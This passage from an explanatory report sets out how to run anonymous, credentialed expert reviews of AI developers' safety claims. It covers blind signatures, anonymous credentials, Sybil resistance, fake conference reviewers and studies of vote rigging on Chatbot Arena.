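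PubPeer controls what commenters may write. Its *Frequently asked questions* says comments must rest on facts that readers can verify from public sources. Commenters may point out that two images match but may not allege fraud. Moderators read anonymous comments and those from new pseudonyms before they appear, which can take a week, but they don't judge whether the science is right. A paper's authors get an alert and can reply. Anyone relying on personal knowledge has to sign their name, which PubPeer concedes makes the site a poor fit for whistleblowers.

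In 2017 PubPeer warned users that a lawsuit would quite likely force it to hand over its database and server logs. After a court fight over a commenter's identity, it stopped logging internet addresses so that it would have nothing to surrender, according to Science Integrity Digest's *pubpeer a website to comment on scientific papers* (2019). A safety review operator should likewise assume that a court order or a leak like the one at the ICLR 2026 conference can expose whatever it stores.

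PubPeer's commenters have found many serious problems. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. Someone had commented on 58% of them on PubPeer beforehand. The ten most prolific commenters with stable names or pseudonyms had made the first comment on 27% of the 800. This favours lasting pseudonyms, because a journal can learn whose comments deserve prompt attention. However, an earlier comment doesn't prove that PubPeer caused a retraction, and a sample of retracted papers can't show how often commenters are wrong.

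Two other studies started from the comments. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, classified comments on 17,244 papers and found that 14,290 had comments reporting error or misconduct. Journals had issued a correction, a warning or a retraction for 21.5% of those. Either journals ignore many valid complaints or many complaints are wrong, and the study did not check which. Wager and Veitch, in *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, read 177 comments on research articles in three medical journals and judged that only 7% raised issues that might need action. The journals' editors had not learned of any problem through PubPeer.

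Wager and Veitch's sample also suggests that anonymity is more useful for allegations of misconduct than for criticism of methods. Five of the seven comments about fabrication, falsification or plagiarism were unsigned, compared with three of the 29 about methods. This is weak evidence, because many of the signed comments came from another site that required names. Reviews of safety claims will mostly concern methods, and readers can't settle disputes about methods by comparing two images. In *PubPeer and Anonymity in Science*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic argues that readers should take concrete, checkable claims seriously whoever makes them, but be wary of anonymous opinions and rumours. By that standard, an anonymous reviewer who finds an arithmetic error in a system card needs no credentials, but one who thinks a model would behave differently in real use needs at least a verified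 qualification.

### Paid evaluations at The Unjournal

The Unjournal, a nonprofit that started in 2022, commissions experts to evaluate research publicly. It knows who they are, checks them for conflicts of interest and lets them decide whether to sign their evaluations. According to its *For prospective evaluators*, it pays $200 to $400 for a prompt, complete evaluation with written comments and numerical ratings. In its own survey, evaluators spent a median of eight hours on each evaluation. Authors get two weeks to respond before the evaluation is published.

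The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, but most don't name the evaluator. A draft page quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis counts anonymous or generic names for 65 of 113 pairings of an evaluator with a paper (57.5%). The Unjournal's *Protecting anonymity* promises anonymous evaluators permanent anonymity, and its managers use pseudonyms or code numbers when discussing these evaluators.

The Unjournal's output is small. Its *Do authors update their papers after Unjournal evaluations?* (2026) tracked 57 evaluations and found 19 with an author response and five that clearly led to substantive changes. These figures can't be compared directly with PubPeer's 21.5%, because The Unjournal evaluates whole papers and PubPeer's commenters mostly report faults. A safety operator could use both methods by commissioning known experts to rate every statement and letting anyone submit an objection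 that readers can check for themselves.

### The case for signing

Named reviewers have to answer for their work. A researcher quoted in The Scientist's *Transparent Peer Review* complains that a sizable number of reviewers do the bare minimum and suggests that publishing signed comments could deter this. The trials offer some evidence that reviewers spend longer when their reviews are signed or published. Signed reviews at the psychiatry journal took an average of 2.05 hours, compared with 1.65 for unsigned ones, and reviewers who expected online publication spent 25 minutes longer than the others. But the first BMJ trial found no such difference, and the extra time led to little measurable improvement in quality.

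Naming reviewers also lets outsiders find conflicts of interest that the operator missed. A reader who knows the reviewer may remember that she advised a rival company or lives with one of the developer's engineers. It also seems unfair for a company to face public criticism from someone who may have a hidden stake in its failure.

A private identity check can supply part of this. The operator or escrow body can verify a reviewer's employer, funding and shareholdings, bar people with serious conflicts and expel anyone who lies. But it can't easily discover friendships, and the public has to trust its work. Publishing each reviewer's conflicts would help, but it would narrow the anonymity set, because perhaps six people in the pool of 40 have worked for a competitor. The operator could instead publish totals for the whole panel, such as "3 of 12 reviewers have worked for a competitor".

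### A rule for choosing

The right arrangement depends on what the reviewer could lose and how many people could have written the review. The operator should count only people who fit everything it will publish, including the reviewer's field, stated conflicts and earlier reviews. Even that count may be too high, because the developer might know who recently asked it awkward questions. The threshold of 50 below is a judgement, because none of these trials tested a threshold.

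| What the reviewer could lose | 50 or more possible authors | Fewer than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Public signature | Public signature |
| Access, funding or a job offer | Lasting pseudonym, with the name in escrow | Fresh anonymity for every review, with the name in escrow |
| A career, legal residence or savings, through dismissal or a lawsuit | Fresh anonymity, with no stored name | No individual review; a rating only within a panel total |

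A tenured biologist with no ties to the developer would sign their review. A junior researcher in the same pool of 40, whose laboratory relies on free access to the developer's models, would use fresh anonymity with escrow. A former employee still bound by a confidentiality agreement might be one of only five people who could have written her review, so the operator could not guarantee her anonymity. If her objection rests entirely on public documents, another reviewer could check it and file it under their own name. If it rests on confidential knowledge, she needs a lawyer and a whistleblowing channel before she submits a rating.

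Reviewers should be free to choose more openness than the table suggests, but they should decide before they rate anything. If they could wait, many would sign only their favorable reviews, and readers would learn to treat anonymity as a sign of an unfavorable one. The Unjournal prefers an early decision but allows a later one, according to its *Evaluation ('refereeing')*. Reviewers can give up their anonymity even years later, but they can't regain it after signing.

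## Checking a reviewer's expertise without recording who they are

An anonymous rating is worth little unless readers can tell that a qualified person gave it, so a body called the issuer has to check each reviewer's qualifications. The issuer will normally learn the reviewer's name. Cryptography can't replace this check, but it can stop the issuer from working out later which reviews that person wrote.

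### What counts as expertise

The statements in a safety claim require different kinds of knowledge to assess, so a single "AI expert" label would be nearly useless. The work samples in this table are suggestions.

| Field | What the reviewer can judge | Evidence of a background in the field | Possible work sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Whether a virology score says much about real laboratory work | Laboratory experience, publications | Find the steps that would fail in a harmless protocol written by a model |
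| Cyber security | Whether a hacking test resembles a real network | Credited vulnerability reports, defensive work | Explain what a simplified test network leaves out |
| Model evaluation | Whether testers drew out the model's full ability | Published tests, or a job running them | Find planted mistakes in a test report |
| Safety engineering | Whether the argument holds and what happens if a control fails | Safety cases for aircraft, railways or reactors | Find a counter-example to a premise |

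Publications are easy to check, but many security testers and company engineers publish little. Employment shows that someone was paid to do the work, but not how well they did it. Vouching can bring in people with neither papers nor a well-known employer, but it favours friends of people already in the group. A graded work sample tests how well someone does the task itself, but takes everyone more time.

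An issuer shouldn't rely on software to read publication lists. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023) compared several matching algorithms with researchers' own ratings of how well they could review papers they had read, and found that the algorithms made many errors. A newer system, described in *MERIT* (2026), corrects some of its predecessor's mistakes but can still mistake shared terminology for shared expertise. For example, such software might credit a geneticist who works on sequence alignment with knowledge of AI alignment.

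### How well credentials predict good reviews

Most of the evidence comes from medical journals, and it is discouraging. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, where editors had scored 2,856 of their reviews from 1 to 5. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers at university-run hospitals did somewhat better. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a model using all the background facts would pick the acceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In an earlier BMJ study, youth and statistical training explained only 2% of the variation in review quality.

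The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly scored badly, and everyone in the study was an established reviewer in one specialty. So the result suggests that further titles add little once people know the field, not that a layperson could do the job. Training may not add much either. According to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, neither written feedback nor popular workshops had improved reviewers' later work.

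Work samples look more promising. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) asked students and recent graduates, nearly all from five leading American universities, to each review one of 19 papers that had no public reviews. The papers' authors and the research team picked the best 52 of the 134 reviews submitted, without seeing the candidates' publication or reviewing history. All 52 writers joined the reviewer pool of ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Only 12% of them would have passed the conference's usual filters for volunteers.

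Senior reviewers who didn't know which group had written each review then scored the newcomers' reviews at 2.26 out of 3, compared with 2.08 for the main pool. But the newcomers also had mentors, more reminders, papers closer to their interests and fewer papers to review (3.0 each against 5.4), so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the selection. *Blended PC Peer Review Model* (2025) offers some support from a software engineering conference, where authors rated 30 of 43 reviews by junior reviewers as good or better, compared with 38 of 65 by regular reviewers.

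An issuer should therefore use publications, employment or vouching to establish a person's field, set a low bar for that evidence, and admit people based on a work sample. The ICML trial took place before AI models could write a competent review. Today a candidate should also have to defend the sample in a live conversation, or the issuer may certify someone whose chatbot wrote it.

### Signing a token without seeing it

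Suppose a biologist has passed the expertise check. The issuer could give her a certificate with a serial number, but it would recognise the number when she used it. A blind signature avoids this. Imagine she seals a slip of paper in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, and the signature copies through to the slip, which the issuer never sees. She then takes the signed slip out at home.

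The cryptographer David Chaum first proposed blind signatures for untraceable payments, according to *RSA Blind Signatures* by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, which specifies the version below. RSA is a widely used signature method with two keys. The issuer signs with a private key and publishes another key that anyone can use to check the signature. In this small example, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 55, the modulus.

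1. The issuer publishes the modulus 55 and the public exponent 3. It keeps the private exponent, 27, secret.
2. The biologist chooses a message, 7, which will be her token, and a blinding factor, 3. She calculates 7 × 3³ = 189, which leaves a remainder of 24, and sends the issuer 24.
3. The issuer, which knows her name and has checked her qualifications, raises 24 to the power of 27. The remainder is 29, and it sends that back.
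4. She removes the blinding factor by dividing by 3. In this arithmetic that means multiplying by 37, because 3 × 37 = 111 leaves 1. So 29 × 37 = 1,073, which leaves 28, her signature.
5. Later she submits an anonymous review with the token 7 and the signature 28. The operator calculates 28³ = 21,952, which leaves 7. That matches the token, so it accepts her as qualified.

This works because the exponents 3 and 27 undo each other. Signing 7 × 3³ gives 3 times the signature on 7, and she can divide out the 3 because she chose it.

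The issuer's records list 24 and 29 beside her name, but neither 7 nor 28. Suppose a second applicant sent 8 and got back 2. The token could equally be his, because a blinding factor of 4 turns 7 into 8 (7 × 4³ = 448, which is 8 modulo 55), and dividing 2 by 4 modulo 55 also gives 28. Even with its complete records, the issuer can't tell which of them wrote the review.

Real keys are much larger, because anyone can factor 55 into 5 × 11 and work out the private exponent. *Privacy Pass Issuance* (Celi, 2024), an internet standard for anonymous tokens, specifies a 2,048-bit key, which means a modulus of about 617 digits. In the small example, anyone could also choose 28, cube it modulo 55 to get 7, and claim to hold a signature on 7. The real protocol prevents this by encoding the token in a special format before signing.

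Companies already use blind signatures. A draft of the IETF's specification, *RSA Blind Signatures* (2023), listed Apple's Private Relay and a Google VPN among its applications. The identity-checking company Persona explains in *Blind RSA* that it knows which customer is requesting a token when it issues one, and uses blind signatures so that the customer can later use it anonymously.

A plain token proves only that the issuer signed it, so the issuer would need a separate key for each field. The IETF's *Partially Blind RSA Signatures* (2025) describes a variant that adds a visible label, such as "biology, expires December 2027". With either method, a dishonest issuer could recognise every applicant by using a different key or expiry date for each. The issuer should therefore use only a few keys and labels and publish them in advance, and reviewers' software should reject any others. A reviewer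 also needs a new token for each review, because using one twice would link the two reviews.

### Proving one fact from a longer document

A reviewer with an anonymous credential doesn't need a stack of tokens. The issuer signs a list of facts about her once, such as her degree, employer, country and work-sample result. Each time she submits a review, her software reveals only the fact the operator needs. This is called selective disclosure.

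Selective disclosure alone doesn't make a reviewer anonymous. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Digital identity wallets* (2025) points out that under the standards behind some digital driving licences, people can hide individual facts but still show the same signature every time, so two organisations that compare records can recognise the same person. An anonymous credential hides the signature too. Each time the reviewer uses it, she sends a new zero-knowledge proof that she has a valid signature on a list of facts that includes the required one, and no two proofs share an identifier.

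A reviewer could instead prove that she belongs to a group of qualified reviewers. Each member publishes a key, and a ring signature shows that one of them signed the review without revealing which one. *PRINCIPIA* (2020), a proposal for decentralised journals, would use ring signatures when assigning anonymous reviewers. Anyone can check the group's size, but if the keys carry names, a developer can also see who its potential critics are.

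Some proofs could use documents that people already hold. Many organisations' mail servers digitally sign each outgoing message, so a researcher could in principle prove that she had sent a message from an account at one of 200 listed universities, without revealing the message or the university. That would show only that she had a university mailbox, which students and administrators also have. A signed email telling her that she had passed the work sample would be much better evidence of expertise.

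Digital identity wallets, phone apps for official documents, may eventually be more convenient. The EU's version will hold education records, but it is running late. EU law set a deadline of 24 December 2026, and by September only three of the 27 countries had delivered a wallet (Euronews, *EU digital wallet*, 2026). A Latvian official has since said that almost no country will meet the deadline and that the wallet will probably launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026).

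An operator starting now shouldn't base its plans on the European digital identity wallet, whose first version won't use anonymous credentials. Bormann and Lehmann (2026), in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*, explain that this is because the methods still need formal standards and the secure chips in phones support only one older type of signature. For now, each wallet will hold batches of single-use credentials, which a malicious issuer could still link to their holder. Bormann and Lehmann roughly estimate that proofs compatible with today's chips would take 0.4 seconds. Two such designs are under consideration for a second version, and one would work with credentials that issuers already sign. Digital rights groups also warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

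### PrePaMS, a working analogue

Psychology students often have to take part in studies to earn their degrees. Some studies admit only people with a certain medical condition or exclude anyone who joined an earlier version, so a list of the studies a student has joined can reveal a lot about them. *PREPAMS* (Meißner, Erb, Kargl and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that lets students prove they qualify without giving their names.

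A student registers under her own name. The service signs her attributes, such as age and handedness, together with a secret key that it can't see. To join a study, her browser proves that she holds a signed key, meets the study's conditions and hasn't already taken part. After several studies, she claims her course credit by name without revealing which studies she took part in.

In a review system, the issuer would register people and the operator would set the conditions for each statement, such as "passed the biology work sample" instead of "is left-handed". If the issuer had also checked employment, a reviewer could prove that she had never worked for the developer without revealing her past employers. The operator could pay reviewers by name without learning which reviews they wrote.

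Meißner and colleagues tested the prototype on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone, using 1,000 simulated participants and studies with up to ten conditions of each type. Proving eligibility took 0.62 seconds on average and at most 4.1. They assumed that the service and the study organisers would pool their information to identify students, which is the right assumption for safety reviews too. The prototype can't hide internet addresses, so users need an anonymity network such as Tor. The service also supplies the code that runs in the browser and could add a back door to it, so a review operator should have a separate body host that code.

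A system can use zero-knowledge proofs without checking reviewers' expertise. Trovò and Massari (2021), in *Ants-Review*, described paid anonymous peer review on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. They planned to use such proofs to hide payments. Access controls in the software determine which accounts count as reviewers, but nothing shows that a reviewer knows the subject.

### How two facts can identify a reviewer

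A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the fact it proves, and that fact may be enough to identify someone. Take a pool of 400 reviewers in which one person in ten trained in virology and, independently, one in ten has worked for an AI company. A reviewer who proves both leaves about four candidates:

400 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 4

A third fact of the same kind would reduce the expected number to 0.4, so the reviewer would probably be the only match. Four is only an average, and there is about a 2% chance that nobody else in the pool shares the first two facts. Real attributes are also rarely independent. Virology and laboratory work go together, so proving both narrows the group less than the formula predicts. Very few people work in both virology and network security, so proving that pair might identify one person.

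The issuer's name is another such fact. If 12 of the 400 got their credentials from one university, naming it cuts the group to 12 before the reviewer has proved anything else. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (Xie, Song and Cai, 2025) describes a credential whose holder proves only that some issuer in a chosen set signed it. Presenting the credential takes up to a second.

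The issuer should check fine details privately and put only broad categories on the credential. Suppose the 400 reviewers divide evenly among biology, cyber security, model evaluation and safety engineering. A reviewer who proves their field could be any of 100 people. If they also prove a fact that half of those people share, they could be any of 50, the minimum suggested earlier for people with something to lose. A third fact that narrowed the group further would take it below that minimum. The pool's 40 experts on biological weapons would be too small a group for a separate category, so they should prove only "biology".

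The operator should publish how many people are in each category, require the same proof from everyone who rates a given statement, and open a category only once it has 50 members. Reviewers' software should block any proof that would narrow the group below that minimum.

If credentials show only broad categories, readers who want a virologist may get an ecologist. The "cannot judge" answer on the rating form helps if reviewers use it honestly for questions outside their expertise. Even with a broad category, a review full of virology will narrow down who could have written it.

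### Revocation and stale expertise

An issuer must be able to cancel a credential that someone has stolen or obtained by fraud. If reviewers had to show their serial numbers for checking against a public list of cancelled ones, they could be traced. Xie and colleagues have the issuer publish a sorted list, which lets a reviewer prove that her number isn't on it without revealing the number. If the list contains 12, 31 and 58, the holder of number 40 proves that her number falls between two neighbouring entries, without revealing which two. Xie and colleagues also found that an earlier design let people with cancelled credentials keep passing the check by using old data.

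Short expiry periods are simpler. Every credential could expire on the next 30 June or 31 December, and the issuer would decline to renew those held by fraudulent reviewers. Everyone needs the same dates, because a personal expiry date could be used to track a reviewer, like a serial number. However, a fraudulent reviewer could continue for up to six months.

Excluding someone for a dishonest review is harder when the review is anonymous, because the issuer doesn't know whose credential to cancel. Meißner and colleagues list several credential schemes that let a service block a misbehaving user without learning who they are. With plain blind tokens, the operator can only discard the review.

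Renewing a credential doesn't show that its holder's knowledge is current. Safety engineering changes slowly, but an expert on model evaluation who stopped following the field two years ago may know only tests that no longer suit current models. It seems reasonable to require a new work sample every year in model evaluation and cyber security, and every three years in the other fields, though no study supports those exact intervals.

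### Issuers that exclude people or share their records

If only universities can issue credentials, independent researchers and people who learned on the job will struggle to get them. The ICML trial shows that ordinary filters can miss many capable people, although its candidates came almost entirely from elite universities. A work sample open to anyone and graded without names would be fairer than vouching. Issuers should publish pass rates for people with and without a university post, and let rejected candidates ask another issuer to grade their sample.

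Using several issuers limits any one issuer's power to exclude people, but it makes the system depend on the least careful of them. Hiding the issuer's name makes this worse, because nobody can tell if the bad reviews all come from people certified by the same lax issuer. The operator should audit a sample of each issuer's decisions before making its credentials indistinguishable from the others.

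An issuer and an operator might also combine their records to identify a reviewer. Blind signatures and anonymous credentials prevent a direct match, but timing can still reveal who she is. If she collects a token at 10:02 and submits a review at 10:05, comparing the two logs will probably identify her. Reviewers should collect tokens in batches, well before the statements they will rate are public, and use an anonymity network both to collect tokens and to submit reviews. The issuer should delete the work samples after any appeal, because it could compare their writing style with published reviews. Blinding also doesn't prevent a dishonest issuer from signing tokens for reviewers who don't exist.

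### The simpler option: a trusted registrar

An operator could avoid the cryptography by having the escrow body described in the previous section also check expertise. This registrar would tell the operator only that, for example, reviewer 117 is a qualified biologist with no ties to the developer.

| | Trusted registrar | Blind tokens | Anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What issuer and operator could learn from combined records | Who wrote every review | Who is qualified; who wrote what only through timing or similar clues | The same as with blind tokens |
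| Conflicts of interest | The registrar can check for each claim | Only what the label covers | The reviewer can prove that she lacks a listed conflict |
| Removing a reviewer | Immediate | When her tokens expire | At expiry, or sooner with a revocation proof |
| Readiness in 2026 | Needs staff and a secure database | Published specifications, commercial use | Working prototypes, standards in progress |

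The registrar works better than blind tokens in most ways because it can correct a mistake, ask a follow-up question and notice that a reviewer has just taken a job with the developer. But it stores reviewers' names, which a court could demand, a hacker could steal or a corrupt employee could leak. The registrar is probably good enough for most reviewers, but those who could lose a career or a visa if they were identified should use blind tokens, which don't require a stored name.

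A new operator could start with both and add anonymous credentials once the standards settle. It should issue tokens to all its reviewers and ask those with little to fear to use them too, because if only the twelve people with the most to lose used tokens, every review with a token would have an anonymity set of twelve.

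## Stopping one party from holding many reviewer accounts

A blind token shows that a qualified person wrote a review, but not whether the same person wrote others. A biologist who collects a batch of twenty tokens could use three to review the same claim, and the operator would count three biologists. The problem would be worse if the operator let anyone register, because one party could open as many accounts as it liked.

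### Why open registration fails

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved that a computer network can't reliably tell whether two unfamiliar accounts belong to different parties unless a central authority vouches for them. This holds even if every message arrives and attackers can't break the cryptography. Without an authority, the network can test a newcomer only by setting a task that uses up some resource or by asking accounts it has already accepted.

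The proofs are about computers, but a review site with no issuer would have the same problems. Suppose the site admits anyone who completes a day-long work sample.

- A company that can spare 30 people for the day gets 30 accounts.
- One person working alone gets 30 accounts in a month, unless everyone has to take the test at the same time.
- If the site also admits anyone with three members vouching for them, three dishonest members can let in any number of fake ones.
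- If 90 honest members test newcomers separately, at times of their own choosing, one person can pass with a different three members under each of 30 names.

To stop one party from holding many accounts, the site would need applicants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests for everyone, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are dishonest members. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for large networks. They are no more realistic here, since an AI developer can spend far more than a doctoral student.

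A site might instead let everyone in and give weight only to accounts that other members endorse. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that this can't work if the reputation function is symmetric, meaning it depends only on the pattern of endorsements and not on whose accounts they are. Their result assumes that accounts are free and that each has a single public reputation.

Suppose Ben, Carla and Dev all endorse Ana, and nobody endorses the other three. Dev opens four new accounts and has three of them endorse the fourth. The two groups have the same pattern of endorsements, so a symmetric function must give Dev's fourth new account the same score as Ana's. Dev used to be level with Ben but now outranks him through that account. A function that gave everyone the same score would resist this attack, but it would be useless. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) presents a stronger version of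 the theorem, in which a single extra account is enough to defeat any symmetric function. PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, is one of the functions that fail.

Functions that start from trusted accounts can do better. One of them, max-flow, treats endorsements as pipes of limited width and calculates how much trust can flow from a trusted account to any other. If Dev gets two units of trust from honest members, none of his accounts can score above two, but thirty accounts could score two each. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, count this as a successful attack because the attacker benefits from the total. An attacker would benefit in the same way on a review site that added up ratings. To prevent this, the operator would have to make all the accounts that entered through Dev share his two units. Somebody would also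 still have to choose the trusted accounts, which brings back the central authority.

### The 94 fake reviewers at AI conferences

OpenReview is a nonprofit platform that manages peer review for most of the leading AI conferences. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview staff found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities in investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. Typically, a dishonest researcher signed up under another researcher's name and publication record, tried to get assigned their own papers to review, and then praised them. Some ran several fake profiles, and others traded favourable reviews with accomplices.

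Each of the 94 profiles had a working email address that OpenReview had verified by sending a link. Of these addresses, 92 belonged to reputable universities and two to defunct institutions whose ".edu" domains still worked. In many cases the impostor, or an accomplice, had a real university account and used it to create an alias that resembled someone else's name.

A university email address therefore doesn't prove who controls it, or that the person has only one. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article about the case cited a 2022 blog post by Nick Wise about universities that sell blocks of addresses to outsiders. Requiring an institutional address also excludes honest people. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of suitable reviewers don't have one, and another commenter, a retired researcher who still reviews papers, complained about the same problem.

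Shah told Retraction Watch that OpenReview had blocked all 94 before they did real damage, and estimated that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake. At that rate, a pool of 400 reviewers would contain about two fake profiles. He based the estimate on his experience with AI conferences, where people usually cheat to get a paper accepted. A developer with a product launch at stake has more reason to cheat and more money to spend on it.

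Shah and colleagues recommend checking that applicants wrote the papers they list, for example by confirming that they control the account that submitted them. An ORCID researcher number isn't enough, because ORCID neither verifies identities nor prevents duplicates. A publishers' trade body suggests checking passports if all other checks fail. An issuer of safety-review credentials could check passports during the live conversation about the work sample. It should also recheck identity at each renewal, since many conferences import last year's reviewers automatically and could keep inviting an undetected impostor for years.

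### Rigged votes at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a public site where visitors compare two answers from unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a ranking that can affect a company's publicity, funding and revenue, so the site offers some evidence of what could happen to safety ratings that companies care about.

The site gives each model a score so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other:

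P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the scores of models A and B. If the scores are equal, each model is predicted to win half the time, and if A's score is 1 higher, A is predicted to win about 73% of the time. The site fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can also change the rank of a third.

Three teams have simulated attacks on copies of the site's past votes. In each simulation, an attacker works out which models wrote the answers and then votes strategically.

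Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. In their simulation, 322 to 1,236 dishonest votes raised a leading model by one place, and 3,127 moved the fifth-placed model to first. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that each vote had more effect when the attacker also rigged contests between other models. With 20,000 votes, this method raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only contests involving that model.

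*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total could move some models up two or three places. With up to 10%, the largest gain was 20 places. The number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones, so a bigger site is only proportionally safer.

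Nobody in these studies tampered with the live ranking, and in January 2025 the site's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate it. The site already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for suspicious voters, and its operators were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Huang and colleagues estimated that attacking a site with no defences would cost about $440. They expected the site's defences to raise this cost substantially, but not to stop a rich attacker from hiring many real people to vote.

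Vendors may also gain an advantage without casting false votes. Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that private testing before release gave some companies more data than others, and that the site showed some models more often and removed others without announcing it. The site published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of the problem is debated. A safety-review operator could create a similar advantage by letting a developer test five wordings of a claim on reviewers and publish only the best-rated one. To prevent this, the operator should publish every version that reviewers rated.

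Statistical checks worked only partly. Min and colleagues found that attackers who cast some normal votes mostly escaped detection. Discarding votes that contradicted a model's past results cut the largest ranking gains from about ten places to six or seven. On a safety panel, that filter could do harm, because the reviewer who disagrees with everyone else may be the one who found the flaw. A panel of seven also produces only seven votes, compared with more than five million in Chatbot Arena's main ranking.

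### One credential and one vote per person

The most direct defence is to give each person only one credential. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that certification by a trusted authority was the most common proposal in the papers it reviewed, and that Douceur had shown it was the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The authority must still check that each person has only one certificate, and the survey notes that Douceur didn't offer a method for doing this.

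Using several issuers makes duplicate accounts harder to prevent, because the same biologist could get a credential from each. The operator could let several issuers judge expertise but have one registrar check identity documents and refuse duplicates. Blind signatures would still keep the registrar from learning who wrote which review.

The operator must also stop people from using one credential twice on the same claim. The reviewer's software can do this by calculating a tag from the claim's identifier and a secret number in her credential. In this example, claim A's identifier is 2, claim B's is 3, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

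| | Tag on claim A | Tag on claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with secret 7 | 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13 | 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2 |
| Reviewer with secret 4 | 2⁴ = 16 | 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12 |

If the first reviewer tries to rate claim A again, her software produces the tag 13 again and the operator rejects the second rating. With numbers this small, anyone could try every secret and discover that the tags 13 and 2 belong to the same person. With numbers hundreds of digits long, and claim numbers that nobody can choose freely, no known method can link the tags on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A zero-knowledge proof shows that she used the secret in her signed credential rather than making up a new one.

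The issuer must sign the reviewer's secret without seeing it, or the issuer could calculate all her tags. Anyone who later steals the secret can also calculate them and trace her past reviews. If she loses her phone, her replacement credential should work only on claims that open afterwards, so that she can't rate a current claim twice.

Blind tokens can enforce the same limit if they carry visible labels. The issuer would give each biologist one token labelled "biology, round 14", one labelled "biology, round 15" and so on, and the operator would later assign one claim to each round. A biologist could still collect tokens in advance, but would have only one for each claim.

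### Raising the price of a new account

Reviewers with lasting pseudonyms can escape a bad record by taking new ones, a problem that Friedman and Resnick examined in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They argued that if people can change names freely, everyone has reason to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. They proposed free pseudonyms that their owners can't replace. An intermediary issues each person only one for a given community, and blind signatures keep the intermediary from learning which one each person got. The serious drawback for safety reviewers is that they can't start again under a new pseudonym if a developer traces the old one to them, so people with a career to lose should use per-claim tags instead.

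Proof-of-personhood schemes try to show that an account belongs to a unique human without requiring a name. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises. Reviewers of OpenAI's claims might reasonably object to using it. Other designers have proposed gatherings held everywhere at the same hour. These meet Douceur's requirement for simultaneous testing, since nobody can attend two at once. Neither method tests expertise, and an issuer that already meets its applicants gains little from either.

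Vouching needs a limit as well as a penalty. Suppose a newcomer needs two members to vouch for them, each member can vouch for two people a year, and newcomers must wait a year before vouching for anyone. Two dishonest members could still control four accounts after the first year and eight after the second. If every member who vouched for a fake account lost their place when it was exposed, each exposure would remove at least three accounts: the fake and the two that vouched for it. Shah and colleagues recommend consequences that spread through the network in this way.

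During probation, new accounts submit ratings that don't count. An attacker used to need many hours of expert work to get each account through probation, but an AI model can now write plausible reviews for dozens of accounts at once. Probation therefore helps only if the operator checks whether the ratings are good.

| Defence | What an attacker must pay | Who is wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| One credential per person | A forged identity or a cooperative expert for each seat | People without accepted documents, or unwilling to show them |
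| Per-claim tag | The price of another credential for each extra vote | Reviewers who lose their secret while a claim is open |
| Unreplaceable pseudonym | Its whole reputation, with no fresh start | Reviewers whose pseudonym has been traced, or who did badly early on |
| Proof of personhood | A willing human for each account, expert or not | People who refuse a scan or can't reach a scanner or gathering |
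| Vouching with a penalty | The places of the members who vouched | Experts who know nobody in the pool |
| Probation | Time, or AI-written reviews good enough to pass | Experts who would only ever review one claim |

An operator should start by issuing one credential per person and using per-claim tags, because together they limit each person to one vote without linking their reviews. Probation can be short. Vouching is best kept for applicants whose identity the registrar can't otherwise confirm.

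### Experts who sell or lend their credentials

None of these defences stops a real expert from selling her vote and letting a developer's contractor decide what she writes. She would still pass the identity check, the work sample would be her own, and the cryptography would work as designed.

A deposit can deter a reviewer from handing over her credential. She would pay perhaps $1,000 when she joins, and anyone who proved that they knew her secret could claim the money and cancel the credential. She could then sell the secret only to a buyer she trusted not to take the deposit. But this would exclude people who can't spare $1,000, and she could still keep the secret and vote as a buyer instructed without risking the deposit.

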